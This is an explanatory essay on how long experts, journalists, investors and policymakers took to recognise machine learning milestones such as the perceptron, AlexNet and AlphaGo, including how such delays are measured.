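# How long experts, the press, investors and governments took to recognise major machine learning breakthroughs

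## What it means to recognise a breakthrough, and how the delay is measured

Recognition delay is the time between someone learning that a machine can do something new and a given audience acting as though the ability is real and important. Each audience has its own delay, because audiences hear of the same result on different days and respond to it in different ways. Four audiences matter most in the history of machine learning: specialists, who research similar systems; the press, which reports technical results to the public; investors, who trade shares in companies that a new ability may help or harm; and policymakers (ministers, legislators and officials), who decide what to fund and what to forbid.

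A delay in recognising a breakthrough can leave people unprepared for its dangers. Software that can find serious security flaws, for example, has that ability from the day it is trained, even if no one outside the laboratory knows. This is why people are interested in what some writers call a fire alarm, a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger many people already suspect.

### The machines and the vocabulary

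Most of the systems in question are neural networks. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes them as information-processing systems made of many simple, interconnected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, which work in parallel to produce an output. Engineers train a network on examples that pair an input with the right output, such as a photograph and the word "cat", rather than writing rules for the task. They run the inputs through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the output is wrong.

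Those adjustable strengths are the network's parameters, or weights, and their number is a rough measure of its size. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), DeepSeek R1, released by a Chinese laboratory in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K3, released by another Chinese laboratory in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Both are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Given the opening of a passage, a language model estimates what comes next, and by repeating this step it can write, answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, which made this ability familiar to the general public in 2022, runs on a language model.

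Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. GPQA, for example, has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and AIME 2024 has problems from an American mathematics competition. Historians can date a jump in a benchmark score, but the score is less useful for deciding whether the jump matters, which is what audiences have mostly disagreed about.

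### Two dates for every delay

Measuring a delay requires choosing when it starts and ends. It can start when the developers obtain a result, when they publish it, or when outsiders can use the system. It can end when an audience first notices the result, when most of its members accept it, or when they take substantial action, such as investing money or passing a law.

The delay has three stages. Noticing lasts until the news reaches the audience, interpreting lasts until the audience has decided that the result is real and what it means, and acting takes up the rest. An audience can be late because nobody in it reads the right journal, because its members read the paper but dismissed the result as a trick, or because they believed it at once but had to wait for a budget.

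Interpretation is the stage of the delay that is hardest to shorten by publishing more. Olazaran, following the sociologist Harry Collins, argues that any experimental result can be interpreted in rival ways, and that a scientific dispute ends when one side has gathered more allies and resources than the other can match. This fits some cases badly, because rival interpretations quickly become harder to sustain when anyone can try a system at home. But it does explain how two competent people can study the same paper for a year and still disagree about whether anything important has happened.

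An invented example shows how the delay is calculated. Suppose a laboratory finds on 4 March 2030 that its new model spots errors in contracts more reliably than experienced lawyers do. It publishes a paper on 3 June and opens the model to the public on 3 September.

| Audience | Notices | Interprets | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 4 June 2030: read the paper | 10 October 2030: most accept the result, having tried the model | 15 January 2031: redirect their own projects |
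| Press | 5 September 2030: first article | 21 October 2030: reporters test the model and describe the ability as fact | 13 January 2031: a newspaper puts a reporter on the subject full time |
| Investors | 5 September 2030: read the article | 6 September 2030: conclude that legal-research firms will lose business | 9 September 2030: sell the shares |
| Policymakers | 11 November 2030: an official writes a briefing note | 20 May 2031: a ministry review finds the ability real and important | 1 July 2033: a law on automated legal advice takes effect |

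The first newspaper article comes 2 days after the public could use the model, 94 days after the paper and 185 days after the result. The law takes effect 1,124 days after the paper, of which noticing took 161, interpreting 190 and acting 773. Someone could truthfully cite the two days to show that society responds quickly to new technology, or the three years and four months from the laboratory's discovery to the law to show that it responds slowly.

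DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, and two studies measured the reaction from different dates. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, list both the release date and a "market-recognition" date a week later, and measure from the release. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, measure from 27 January, when mainstream attention peaked, because the social network they studied serves a general audience. In ten of the eleven communities for which they had enough data, activity peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after that date, which was more than eight days after the release.

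The later start also leaves one of their more interesting findings outside the interval. Groups close to AI practice, such as AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers, began posting slightly more soon after 20 January, while posting by groups farther from the subject stayed largely flat until the 27th. The two sets noticed about a week apart but peaked at almost the same time.

### What each measure picks up

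Researchers cannot observe recognition directly, so they date it from the evidence it leaves. For specialists, the traditional evidence is citations in other papers. Citations lag behind opinion because someone has to write, submit and publish the citing paper first. They also don't always show approval, since researchers sometimes cite work to dispute it. Some papers, which bibliographers call sleeping beauties, go largely uncited for years before citations pick up.

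Counts of news articles serve the same purpose for the press. Taylor (2023), in *Slow, slow, quick, quick, slow*, followed 7,739 papers by researchers at British universities, published between 2008 and 2013, and checked six times up to 2021 who had mentioned them. Of the papers from 2008, 4.1% had some news coverage by the age of five and 20.6% by the age of thirteen. Part of that rise came about because Altmetric, the company that supplied the counts, improved its method of finding mentions in 2014. The share nearly doubled between the 2013 and 2014 checks, to 7.5%. But it kept rising for years afterwards, so late coverage does happen.

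Nearly four in five of those papers had no recorded news coverage after thirteen years, so for most research the press delay has no end date. The universities Taylor studied also attract about twice the usual attention, and Taylor cites an earlier study in which fewer than 0.5% of papers in mathematics and computer science had reached the news.

A count of articles or posts measures attention, not belief. Huynh and colleagues counted any post containing the word "deepseek". They estimated how much the rate of starting to post rose on the day of the event among people who followed nobody already doing so. It rose about 112-fold among accounts that campaign for AI and about 110-fold among accounts that campaign against it. Attention rose almost equally in the two groups, though they probably had different opinions of the event.

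Surveys of experts come closest to measuring specialist opinion directly. But each survey records opinion on only one date, so a change between two surveys could have happened at any time between them. Respondents may also have reasons to distort their answers slightly. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, many of whom admitted that they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to win funds. The interviewees also agreed that they had different ideas of what AI is, which is a problem for any questionnaire that uses the word without defining it.

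Investors' reactions can be measured most precisely, because share prices are time-stamped and investors risk money when they trade. The standard method is the event study, which compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return it would normally have earned. The difference is the abnormal return (AR). *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya, Paudyal and Sreesing, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The researcher uses a quiet period before the event, perhaps 250 trading days, to estimate how the share tends to move with the market. The abnormal return is then AR = R − (a + bM), where R is the share's actual return on the day, M is the market's return, b is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and a is the share's usual return when the market's return is zero.

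In the invented example, a legal-research firm's shares fall 8% on 9 September 2030 while the market falls 1%. If a is zero and b is 1.5, the firm's expected return is −1.5%, so its abnormal return is −6.5%. A cruder version of the method subtracts the market's return instead, giving −7%, and works about as well over short periods.

Ekkayokkaya and colleagues insist that the event date must be the day the market first learns the news, and that a wrong date pushes the measured reaction towards zero. A researcher who dated the invented breakthrough to the paper of 3 June would find no abnormal return and might conclude that investors did not care. Widening the window to run from June to September would capture the fall, but longer windows give noisier estimates because they also take in other news about the firm.

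An event study is an odd way to measure delay, because it assumes that investors respond promptly to news and uses that assumption to estimate how much the news was worth. If investors respond late, researchers cannot use the method to distinguish a slow response to the old news from a prompt response to something newer. Taboga notes that the shares moved after the first adoption figures and outside analyses of R1 had circulated, and these may have been what surprised investors. He also calls the boundaries of his event windows somewhat arbitrary, points out that companies were reporting earnings at the same time, and presents his figures as plain price changes, without adjusting for the market or claiming causation. An event study requires a traded price as well. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in July 2026, so Taboga had to use futures contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges,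 where low liquidity may make prices less informative.

The evidence that policymakers have recognised a breakthrough is a dated official record, such as a strategy, a budget line or a law. These dates are easy to find but hard to interpret. Ekkayokkaya and colleagues warn that people in the market have usually anticipated a rule before the day it takes effect. A law's date also includes the time that legislators need to pass any law, and a government may act for reasons that have little to do with the breakthrough. Citations in policy documents are also slow to appear. In Taylor's sample, only 1.1% of the 2008 papers had been cited in a policy document by the age of five, against 18.6% by thirteen, and a first citation was most likely between five and ten years after publication. Some of that growth comes from better data collection, since Altmetric began indexing policy documents only in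 2013 and kept adding sources.

### The trap of hindsight

The largest distortion in measuring delay comes from the choice of which claims to study. People study how a claim came to be recognised because it later proved to be a breakthrough. Claims that specialists doubted and that came to nothing drop out of the record, so the doubt that remains in it is nearly all mistaken. If specialists doubted a hundred striking claims and five turned out to be right, a history of those five would show only the specialists' mistakes, even though they were right about the other 95.

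Taylor's design avoids the problem because the sample was meant to represent what the universities published, whatever became of each paper. Histories of AI milestones almost always start with known successes and count backwards. Olazaran quotes the historian of science Thomas Kuhn on why this comes naturally: after the prevailing view in a field changes, its textbooks are rewritten, and the past comes to look like a direct path to the present view.

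Doubt about a method counts as a delay in recognising it only if the evidence available at the time should have been enough to remove that doubt. By Olazaran's account, the dispute over whether neural networks were worth pursuing was settled against them in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. Those twenty years are not necessarily a recognition delay, because the networks that researchers could build in the 1960s were weak, and a sceptic who declined to fund them in 1970 was judging the machines that existed.

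### The perceptron, 1958

The opposite mistake is to believe too early. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, presented the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort images. Rosenblatt (1958) described it as a machine that senses, recognises, remembers and responds "like the human mind". Its sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, was hardly more cautious. The July issue of the office's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) announced that Rosenblatt had demonstrated and proven the concept of a system that could recognise its surroundings without human training or control. At the time, the perceptron was a simulation on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer, and the newsletter's next paragraph put the pilot machine about a year from completion.

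The press noticed the perceptron immediately. On 13 July, the New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The newspaper cited the Navy as expecting machines that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their existence, according to The Conversation. Rosenblatt made much the same claim about reproduction and consciousness, according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, and that magazine's own stories at the time called perceptrons "Machines that learn". The finished perceptron had a grid of 400 light sensors and sorted images into two categories.

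Measured by first notice, the press delay in 1958 was close to zero. But reporters misinterpreted the machine. They had little to go on, since no outsider could try it and both the inventor and the sponsor stood to gain from a large claim. Galanos finds the same incentive sixty years later, and reports that investors lost trust in researchers whose grand promises failed. A false alarm of this kind probably lengthens the next delay, because the people who were fooled become more sceptical of later claims.

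The 1958 newspaper story was partly right as a forecast about a line of research, though about six decades early. Modern neural networks descend from the perceptron, and some can now see, talk and write. But a reader in 1958 would have taken the story as an account of what Rosenblatt had built or was about to build, and as that it was wrong. In 1967 Science News reported on a promising speech-recognition device at IBM, of a different design from the perceptron, that could recognise the words one through nine.

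## AlexNet, 2012: specialists took a year or two, investors far longer

AlexNet is a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto to name the objects in photographs. In 2012 they entered it in the main contest for such programs and beat the next team by about ten percentage points. Many histories of modern AI start from that win. AlexNet makes a good first case because the result has a clear date, some people who doubted it later explained why, and the network ran on chips from a listed company, Nvidia.

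### What vision researchers believed

Before 2012, a typical program for recognising objects worked in two stages. Its designers first chose by hand which measurements, or features, to take from an image. A popular one, SIFT, records which way the edges run in each small block of the picture. The second stage, the only one that learned from examples, was a standard algorithm that used those measurements to classify the picture as, say, a cat or a bus.

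AlexNet is a convolutional neural network, a type that learns both stages. It passes small filters across the image and learns their weights in training, so nobody has to choose beforehand what to measure. The French computer scientist Yann LeCun had used such networks to read handwriting since around 1990, and at one point his system read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The approach did badly on larger, messier images, and most researchers moved to other methods.

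By the 2000s neural networks had become slightly embarrassing. Metz (2021) reports in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that researchers who still worked on them often replaced "neural network" in their papers with something less likely to offend. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, remembers a joke that having the phrase in a title lowered a paper's chances at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that, at about the time of AlexNet, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

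That account comes from the side that won the argument, but Malik, who counts himself among the sceptics, describes the same mood. He recalls telling Hinton that vision researchers would need to see results on the real-world datasets they used themselves.

For most of this period the sceptics judged the available networks correctly. Krizhevsky and colleagues concede that networks with many layers needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s. AlexNet's design differed little from the one LeCun published in 1998, but it had 60 million weights instead of 60,000. The sceptics were wrong to assume that a vision system would always need careful hand design, however much data and computing power became available.

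### The contest

The data came from ImageNet, a project that Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton in 2007 and later moved to Stanford. Her team paid online workers to label 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. Few specialists took much notice. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far", and when she presented the dataset in 2009 the conference gave her a poster rather than a talk. To attract interest, she turned part of it into an annual contest with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs.

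Entrants competed on top-5 error, the percentage of photographs for which the correct label was not among a program's five guesses. Five guesses are fairer than one because each photograph has a single official label but may show several things. Krizhevsky and colleagues mention a photograph labelled "cherry" in which the intended subject is unclear.

| Year | Teams | Winner's top-5 error | Winner's method |
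|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | convolutional network (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | convolutional networks |
| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | convolutional network |

These figures come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues. After the second year Li wondered whether the project had been a mistake. The 2012 runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the established approach had stopped improving on this test.

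The Toronto team's 15.3% error rate is usually compared with the runner-up's 26.2%, but the comparison is not quite like for like because the team had added two networks first trained on the whole of ImageNet. Using only the contest's training data, they reached 16.4% by averaging the predictions of five networks. A single network reached 18.2%, still eight points better than the runner-up.

The contest was also a blind test. The organisers collected new photographs, gave them to the entrants without labels, and scored the submitted guesses on their own server. They never published the answers, except those for 2010, so Krizhevsky and colleagues could not give test scores for all the networks they had tried. CASP, the protein structure prediction contest that AlphaFold later entered, also withholds its answers. Toronto could hardly have picked easy photographs or a weak opponent, since the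 organisers chose the photographs and the other teams entered their own best systems. It would also have been hard to accuse the organiser of favouring neural networks, which, Li writes, most people in the field saw as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

A blind test can show that a score is genuine, but not how much it matters for other tasks, which the specialists went on to argue about.

### Florence, October 2012

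The contest's workshop took place at a computer vision conference in Florence. Li had planned to stay home in California with her baby, but after seeing the result she made the twenty-hour journey. Krizhevsky presented to a packed room. Afterwards LeCun stood up and called the network a turning point in the history of computer vision, adding "This is proof."

Others were less sure. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes an anonymous French vision researcher who recalled the field's leading figures objecting on the spot that the method would not work for recognising objects. Someone asked whether the network's answers would hold if the image shifted. Krizhevsky, who knew little about computer vision, did not understand the question, and LeCun answered it. Telling the story in 2018, the interviewee exaggerated details, making Krizhevsky about 17 and giving the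 network 100 million weights. But the interviewee's explanation for the hostility, that the result had made ten years of the audience's skill obsolete, is believable. Hsu (2025), the Computer History Museum's curator of software history, also writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that the veterans in the room were not convinced.

Malik was there too. By his account everyone was impressed, and the debate was about how general the finding was. He lists three doubts:

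- Would success at naming the main object in a photograph extend to object detection, which means finding every object in a scene and drawing a box around each?
- Could other groups repeat the result, or was it fragile?
- Could anyone trust the training method? Stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm that trains these networks, adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the error on a small batch of examples. It can settle on weights that no small step would improve, even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

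All three were sensible questions. Nobody who asked them was denying the score.

### What answered the doubts

Doubt about whether others could replicate the result faded fastest. In the 2013 contest the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks, and at least eight teams beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. Oxford's group, which had scored 27.0% in 2012 with hand-designed features, cut its error to 15.2%, and Amsterdam's went from 29.6% to 14.3%. The number of teams quadrupled, although a new object detection task accounts for some of the newcomers. The Toronto team had published its code, which helped.

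Object detection took longer, and for a year the evidence supported the sceptics. The winner of the 2013 detection task, again from Amsterdam, relied mainly on hand-designed colour features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. Several entries that relied more on such networks did worse.

In November 2013 a Berkeley group that included Malik published R-CNN in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013). The group set out to settle the argument in Florence, which they describe as vigorous. R-CNN uses an existing algorithm to propose about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object. It stretches or squeezes each region to a fixed size and passes it through a network of AlexNet's design, which outputs 4,096 numbers describing the region. Simple classifiers, one for each kind of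 object, then use those numbers to decide what the region contains. Detection datasets were too small to train such a large network from scratch, so the group trained it first on the ImageNet contest data and then on the detection images.

They tested R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, which vision researchers regarded as the standard benchmark. Its score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a program finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. On the 2010 version, an Amsterdam system that used hand-designed features scored 35.1%. R-CNN scored 50.2%, and 53.7% after the group added a step that corrects the position of the boxes. Both systems used the same proposed regions, so most of the gain must have come from the learned features. On the 2012 version, R-CNN beat the previous best score by more than 30% in relative terms.

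The success depended on how the group used the network. Girshick and colleagues cite a rival attempt from about the same time, in which a network predicted the positions of the boxes directly. That method scored 30.5% on the 2007 version of the benchmark, against 58.5% for R-CNN. A researcher who tried the rival method first might reasonably have concluded that the sceptics were right.

The third doubt was whether the training method was reliable, and in 2017 Malik still knew of no convincing theoretical proof that it was. But by then students, academics and company engineers had used it successfully on so many problems that vision researchers no longer waited for a proof.

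Thirteen months passed between the Florence workshop and R-CNN. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that the field switched "over the next year or two", and Malik says the evidence took a year or two to become clear. Both accounts date from 2017 and come from opposite sides of the original disagreement. The 2013 contest entries support them, though contest entrants have more reason than most to copy the previous year's winner. The entries also show that specialists began using the method before they had finished interpreting the result. Malik says that sceptics and believers alike went back to their laboratories to try it, which was already a change of direction for a vision researcher.

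Dating AlexNet's recognition by citations would put it much later. Malik counted 10,245 citations when the paper was less than five years old, and Hsu gives more than 172,000 by March 2025. About 94% of the citations therefore came after Malik's count, when the field had already changed its mind.

According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error in later contests fell to 3.57% in 2015, below a trained human's error rate of roughly 5%, and to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the task.

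### Should the clock start earlier?

Convolutional networks trained on graphics chips had won image recognition contests before AlexNet. Dan Cireşan and others at Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland won four in 2011, including one on German traffic signs. Their network identified 99.46% of the traffic sign images correctly, against 98.84% for the average of 32 human participants and 99.22% for the best. Its error was about half the average human's and a sixth of that of the best competing method without neural networks, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber's history of the field. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, a technical report by Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, presented the result in February 2012, eight months before Florence. Schmidhuber counts eight contest wins by his team between 2009 and 2012 in *My First Deep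 Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). One of the 2012 wins was for detecting dividing cells in images of breast tissue, so a neural network had already won a narrow detection contest.

Speech recognition had switched to deep networks even earlier. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a network on Nvidia chips to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised him. In slides presented at a vision conference in June 2013, LeCun (2013) dated the switch to 2010 for speech and 2012 for object recognition.

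The specialists' delay up to R-CNN is thirteen months if counted from AlexNet, about two years if counted from the traffic-sign work, and about four if counted from the speech work. The right starting date depends on which ability people were supposed to recognise. Before 2012 no program could name everyday objects in photographs with anything like AlexNet's accuracy, so for that ability the right date is October 2012. But by 2011 there was already good evidence for the broader claim that large networks trained on graphics chips could beat hand-designed features. Krizhevsky and colleagues knew of this evidence, since they cite Cireşan's work and describe their own design as somewhat similar.

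Hsu says the earlier wins did not move the field because the datasets were small. Malik similarly says that vision researchers regarded the popular small datasets, such as one of handwritten digits, as toys. The objection had some merit in 2011. LeCun's cheque reader had shown since the mid-1990s that neural networks could do well on narrow, tidy images, and the sceptics accepted this but still doubted that the networks would do well on photographs. Traffic signs are also narrow and tidy, and even Schmidhuber concedes in his history that children remained much better at recognising things in general. Both sides expected further wins of that kind, but the sceptics had not expected AlexNet's result, which was on data they could not call a toy.

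### The newspapers

The New York Times put deep learning, as Hinton and others called the use of many-layered networks, on its front page less than eight weeks after Florence. *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* (Markoff, 2012), published online on 23 November, described startling gains in vision, speech and drug discovery. It covered the traffic signs, a Google experiment with 16,000 computers, and a Microsoft demonstration in China that turned a speaker's English into spoken Mandarin. Its main example was a contest sponsored by the drug company Merck, which Hinton's students had won in October by predicting which molecules might make useful drugs.

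The press noticed deep learning quickly, but Markoff's newspaper article does not mention the ImageNet contest, whose result historians now treat as the turning point. The result probably looked like one good score among several. Markoff was more careful than the reporters of 1958 had been, and told readers that the field had a long record of misplaced enthusiasm.

The long-term trend in press coverage of AI does not fit the timing of AlexNet well. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) measured the share of New York Times articles that discussed AI each year from 1986 to mid-2016. They searched more than three million articles for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and had three people judge whether each of the more than 8,000 results was really about AI. The share fell from 1987, when funding and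 enthusiasm for AI collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to rise sharply in late 2009, three years before AlexNet.

Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers had discussed the field's long-term future. That revival fits the speech results better than the image results. The most typical topics of AI articles from 2010 to 2015 include driverless vehicles, start-ups and "doomsday" as well as computer vision, which suggests that reporters were responding more to products and fears than to benchmark scores.

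The study is a limited test of AlexNet's effect. It follows one newspaper, and its search terms would miss an article about image recognition that never used the word AI. The share was already climbing in 2012, so AlexNet did not start the rise, and any extra coverage it produced would be hard to separate from the trend. The first national AI strategies came even later, after AlphaGo.

### Buyers and shareholders

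Technology companies employed specialists, so they moved faster than anyone else outside the field. Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu, had been on the team that won the first ImageNet contest in 2010 with hand-designed features. Days after the Toronto paper appeared, he urged his superiors to recruit Hinton, and a Baidu vice president offered $12 million to hire Hinton and his two students for a few years.

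Hinton asked whether he could seek other offers. He set up a company, DNNresearch, with three people and no products. In December 2012 he auctioned it by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, where the NIPS conference was being held. According to Metz, the bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a little-known London start-up. Each new bid had to raise the price by at least $1 million within an hour. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google, although the bidding could have gone higher.

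Two months after Florence, three large companies had shown they would pay tens of millions of dollars for three people who understood the method. The price also reflected what the bidders already knew from elsewhere, since Microsoft and Google had been using deep networks in their products and research.

Ordinary shareholders could not bid for DNNresearch, but they could buy Nvidia shares. In late 2006 the company had announced CUDA, a system that lets programmers use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. Wall Street disliked the expense, and by the end of 2008 the share price had fallen by 70%, according to the journalist Stephen Witt, quoted by Understanding AI. The whole market crashed in 2008, so CUDA explains only part of that fall. Nvidia did not recognise the opportunity either. After the speech results of 2009, Hinton wrote to the company that he had just told a thousand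 machine learning researchers to buy its cards, and asked for a free one, but it refused. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. In 2012 the market valued Nvidia at less than $10 billion.

Nvidia's management responded to AlexNet before its shareholders did. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, emailed staff after AlexNet to say that Nvidia was now an AI company, and Digital Trends quotes a colleague who recalled that the change took a weekend. The shares disappointed employees for a long time. Witt told Fortune (2025) that many of them had bought stock through a company scheme and watched it fall by 50% or 60% before it rose sharply.

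Investors had noticed by November 2017, when Lashinsky described Nvidia as "an overnight success story years in the making" in *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang Has a Long-Term Plan to Conquer AI*. That puts their delay at up to five years, if the end point is general awareness that Nvidia had become an AI company. The largest revaluation came much later. On 25 May 2023, after news that ChatGPT had been trained on an Nvidia supercomputer, Nvidia's value rose by about $200 billion (Witt, *The Chosen Chip*, 2023). By 2024 it was worth more than $3 trillion, over 300 times its value in 2012.

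Not all of that was delay. Most of the later demand came from language models, which an investor could not have predicted from a program that named objects in photographs. It was also unclear in 2012 whether researchers would keep using Nvidia's chips or a rival would make better ones. A share price is supposed to reflect the average of many possible futures, and the one that happened was among the best for Nvidia.

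Still, newspaper readers could have worked out the argument for buying Nvidia's shares. Markoff credited part of the progress to graphics processors, and he ended his article with Hinton saying that the method "scales beautifully", so that one only had to keep making the networks bigger and faster. The article did not name Nvidia, so readers would have had to find out who made the chips. They would also have had to believe Hinton's forecast, although the same newspaper had printed the Navy's overoptimistic forecast about the perceptron in 1958.

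## AlphaGo, 2015 to 2017: a televised match that moved governments

DeepMind, the London company that bid for Hinton's start-up in 2012 and joined Google in 2014, built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who was among the world's best players, in front of a huge live audience. Two days after the last game, South Korea's president promised a trillion won for AI research. Many writers also attribute China's national AI plan of July 2017 to the match. No government had responded to AlexNet with a national strategy, so AlphaGo is the earlier of the two cases in which policymakers visibly reacted to a machine learning result.

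### Why Go resisted computers

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 moves per game, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. Following every line of play to the end would mean checking roughly 10¹²³ sequences in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go. Both are impossible, so a chess program looks some way ahead and scores the positions it reaches.

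Go programmers could not find a good way to score a position. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto explain in *Go-bot, Go* (2014) that a chess program can get a decent score by adding up the value of the pieces and of the squares they stand on. In Go, a single stone is worth very little, and the score depends on which groups of stones will survive. That may depend on the whole board and on moves far in the future.

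Around 2005 programmers found a way to avoid scoring positions, called Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, the program plays many random games to the end and counts how often each candidate move leads to a win. If random games win 73% of the time after one move and 54% after another, the first is probably better. The program spends more of its simulations on the promising moves, then plays the move with the most wins, not the highest win rate, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games are better evidence than 7 in 10. By 2014 the program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional who gave it a head start of four stones, which made it about as good as a very strong amateur. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that progress had slowed, but that programs would "eventually" match the best humans.

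### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search used by earlier Go programs and added convolutional networks, the type that AlexNet had made standard for images. The networks took the board as input much as AlexNet took a photograph. Ilya Sutskever, who helped design AlexNet, was also one of the AlphaGo paper's twenty authors.

DeepMind trained the first one, a policy network, on 30 million positions from games people had played online, to predict the human's next move. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward. The copy played against older versions of itself, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to make it win more often. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

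The last network, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position, a job that programmers had given up on. In the first attempt, the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result. DeepMind solved this by having the program play 30 million games against itself and taking one position from each.

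In a real game, AlphaGo simulated many possible continuations. At each step of a simulation it picked the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that used the move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability that the policy network gave the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move that the network favours therefore gets an early trial, but after nine trials its bonus has shrunk to a tenth and the results count for more. When the simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it as

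V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one quick game played out from there, and λ sets the balance between them. An even balance, λ = 0.5, worked best. AlphaGo finally played the move it had tried most often.

On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. Even without search, its networks played about as well as the best earlier programs.

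### What forecasters had expected

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a computer was at least a decade away from beating a professional Go player. They cite two works, from 2000 and 2002, and an article in Wired, which the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014) dates to 12 May 2014. Infoproc's *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reprints the passage in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, was asked when a machine would win without a head start. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like making predictions.

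The other forecasts on record are more varied.

| Made in | Forecaster | When computers would beat the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go enthusiast | 2097 or later |
| 2007 | Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue | about 2017 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, extending the past trend in programs' strength | 2015 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | about 2024 |

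Hut, whose forecast the Deccan Herald reprinted from The New York Times, admitted in 2016 that he had been "way off". Feng-Hsiung Hsu predicted the date almost exactly but was wrong to doubt that Monte Carlo techniques would play a significant part. Yamashita's extrapolation was out by about a year. Its accuracy is easy to overrate, because people can usually find a good forecast in hindsight, but it does show that the programs' published strength pointed to a much earlier date than the "decade" in DeepMind's paper.

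Coulom's estimate was also understandable. Most Go programs were the work of one person or a few, and a forecast based on their progress does not account for a rich company taking up the problem. The version of AlphaGo that first played a professional ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips.

### A result kept private for 110 days

In the autumn of 2015 a caller asked Toby Manning, treasurer of the British Go Association, whether he was free from 5 to 9 October, but would not say why. According to Manning's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, DeepMind explained only after he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. It wanted a referee for a match between AlphaGo and Fan Hui, a professional living in France who had won the last three European championships.

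AlphaGo won all five formal games against the professional player Fan Hui, who won two of the five faster games they also played. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a head start.

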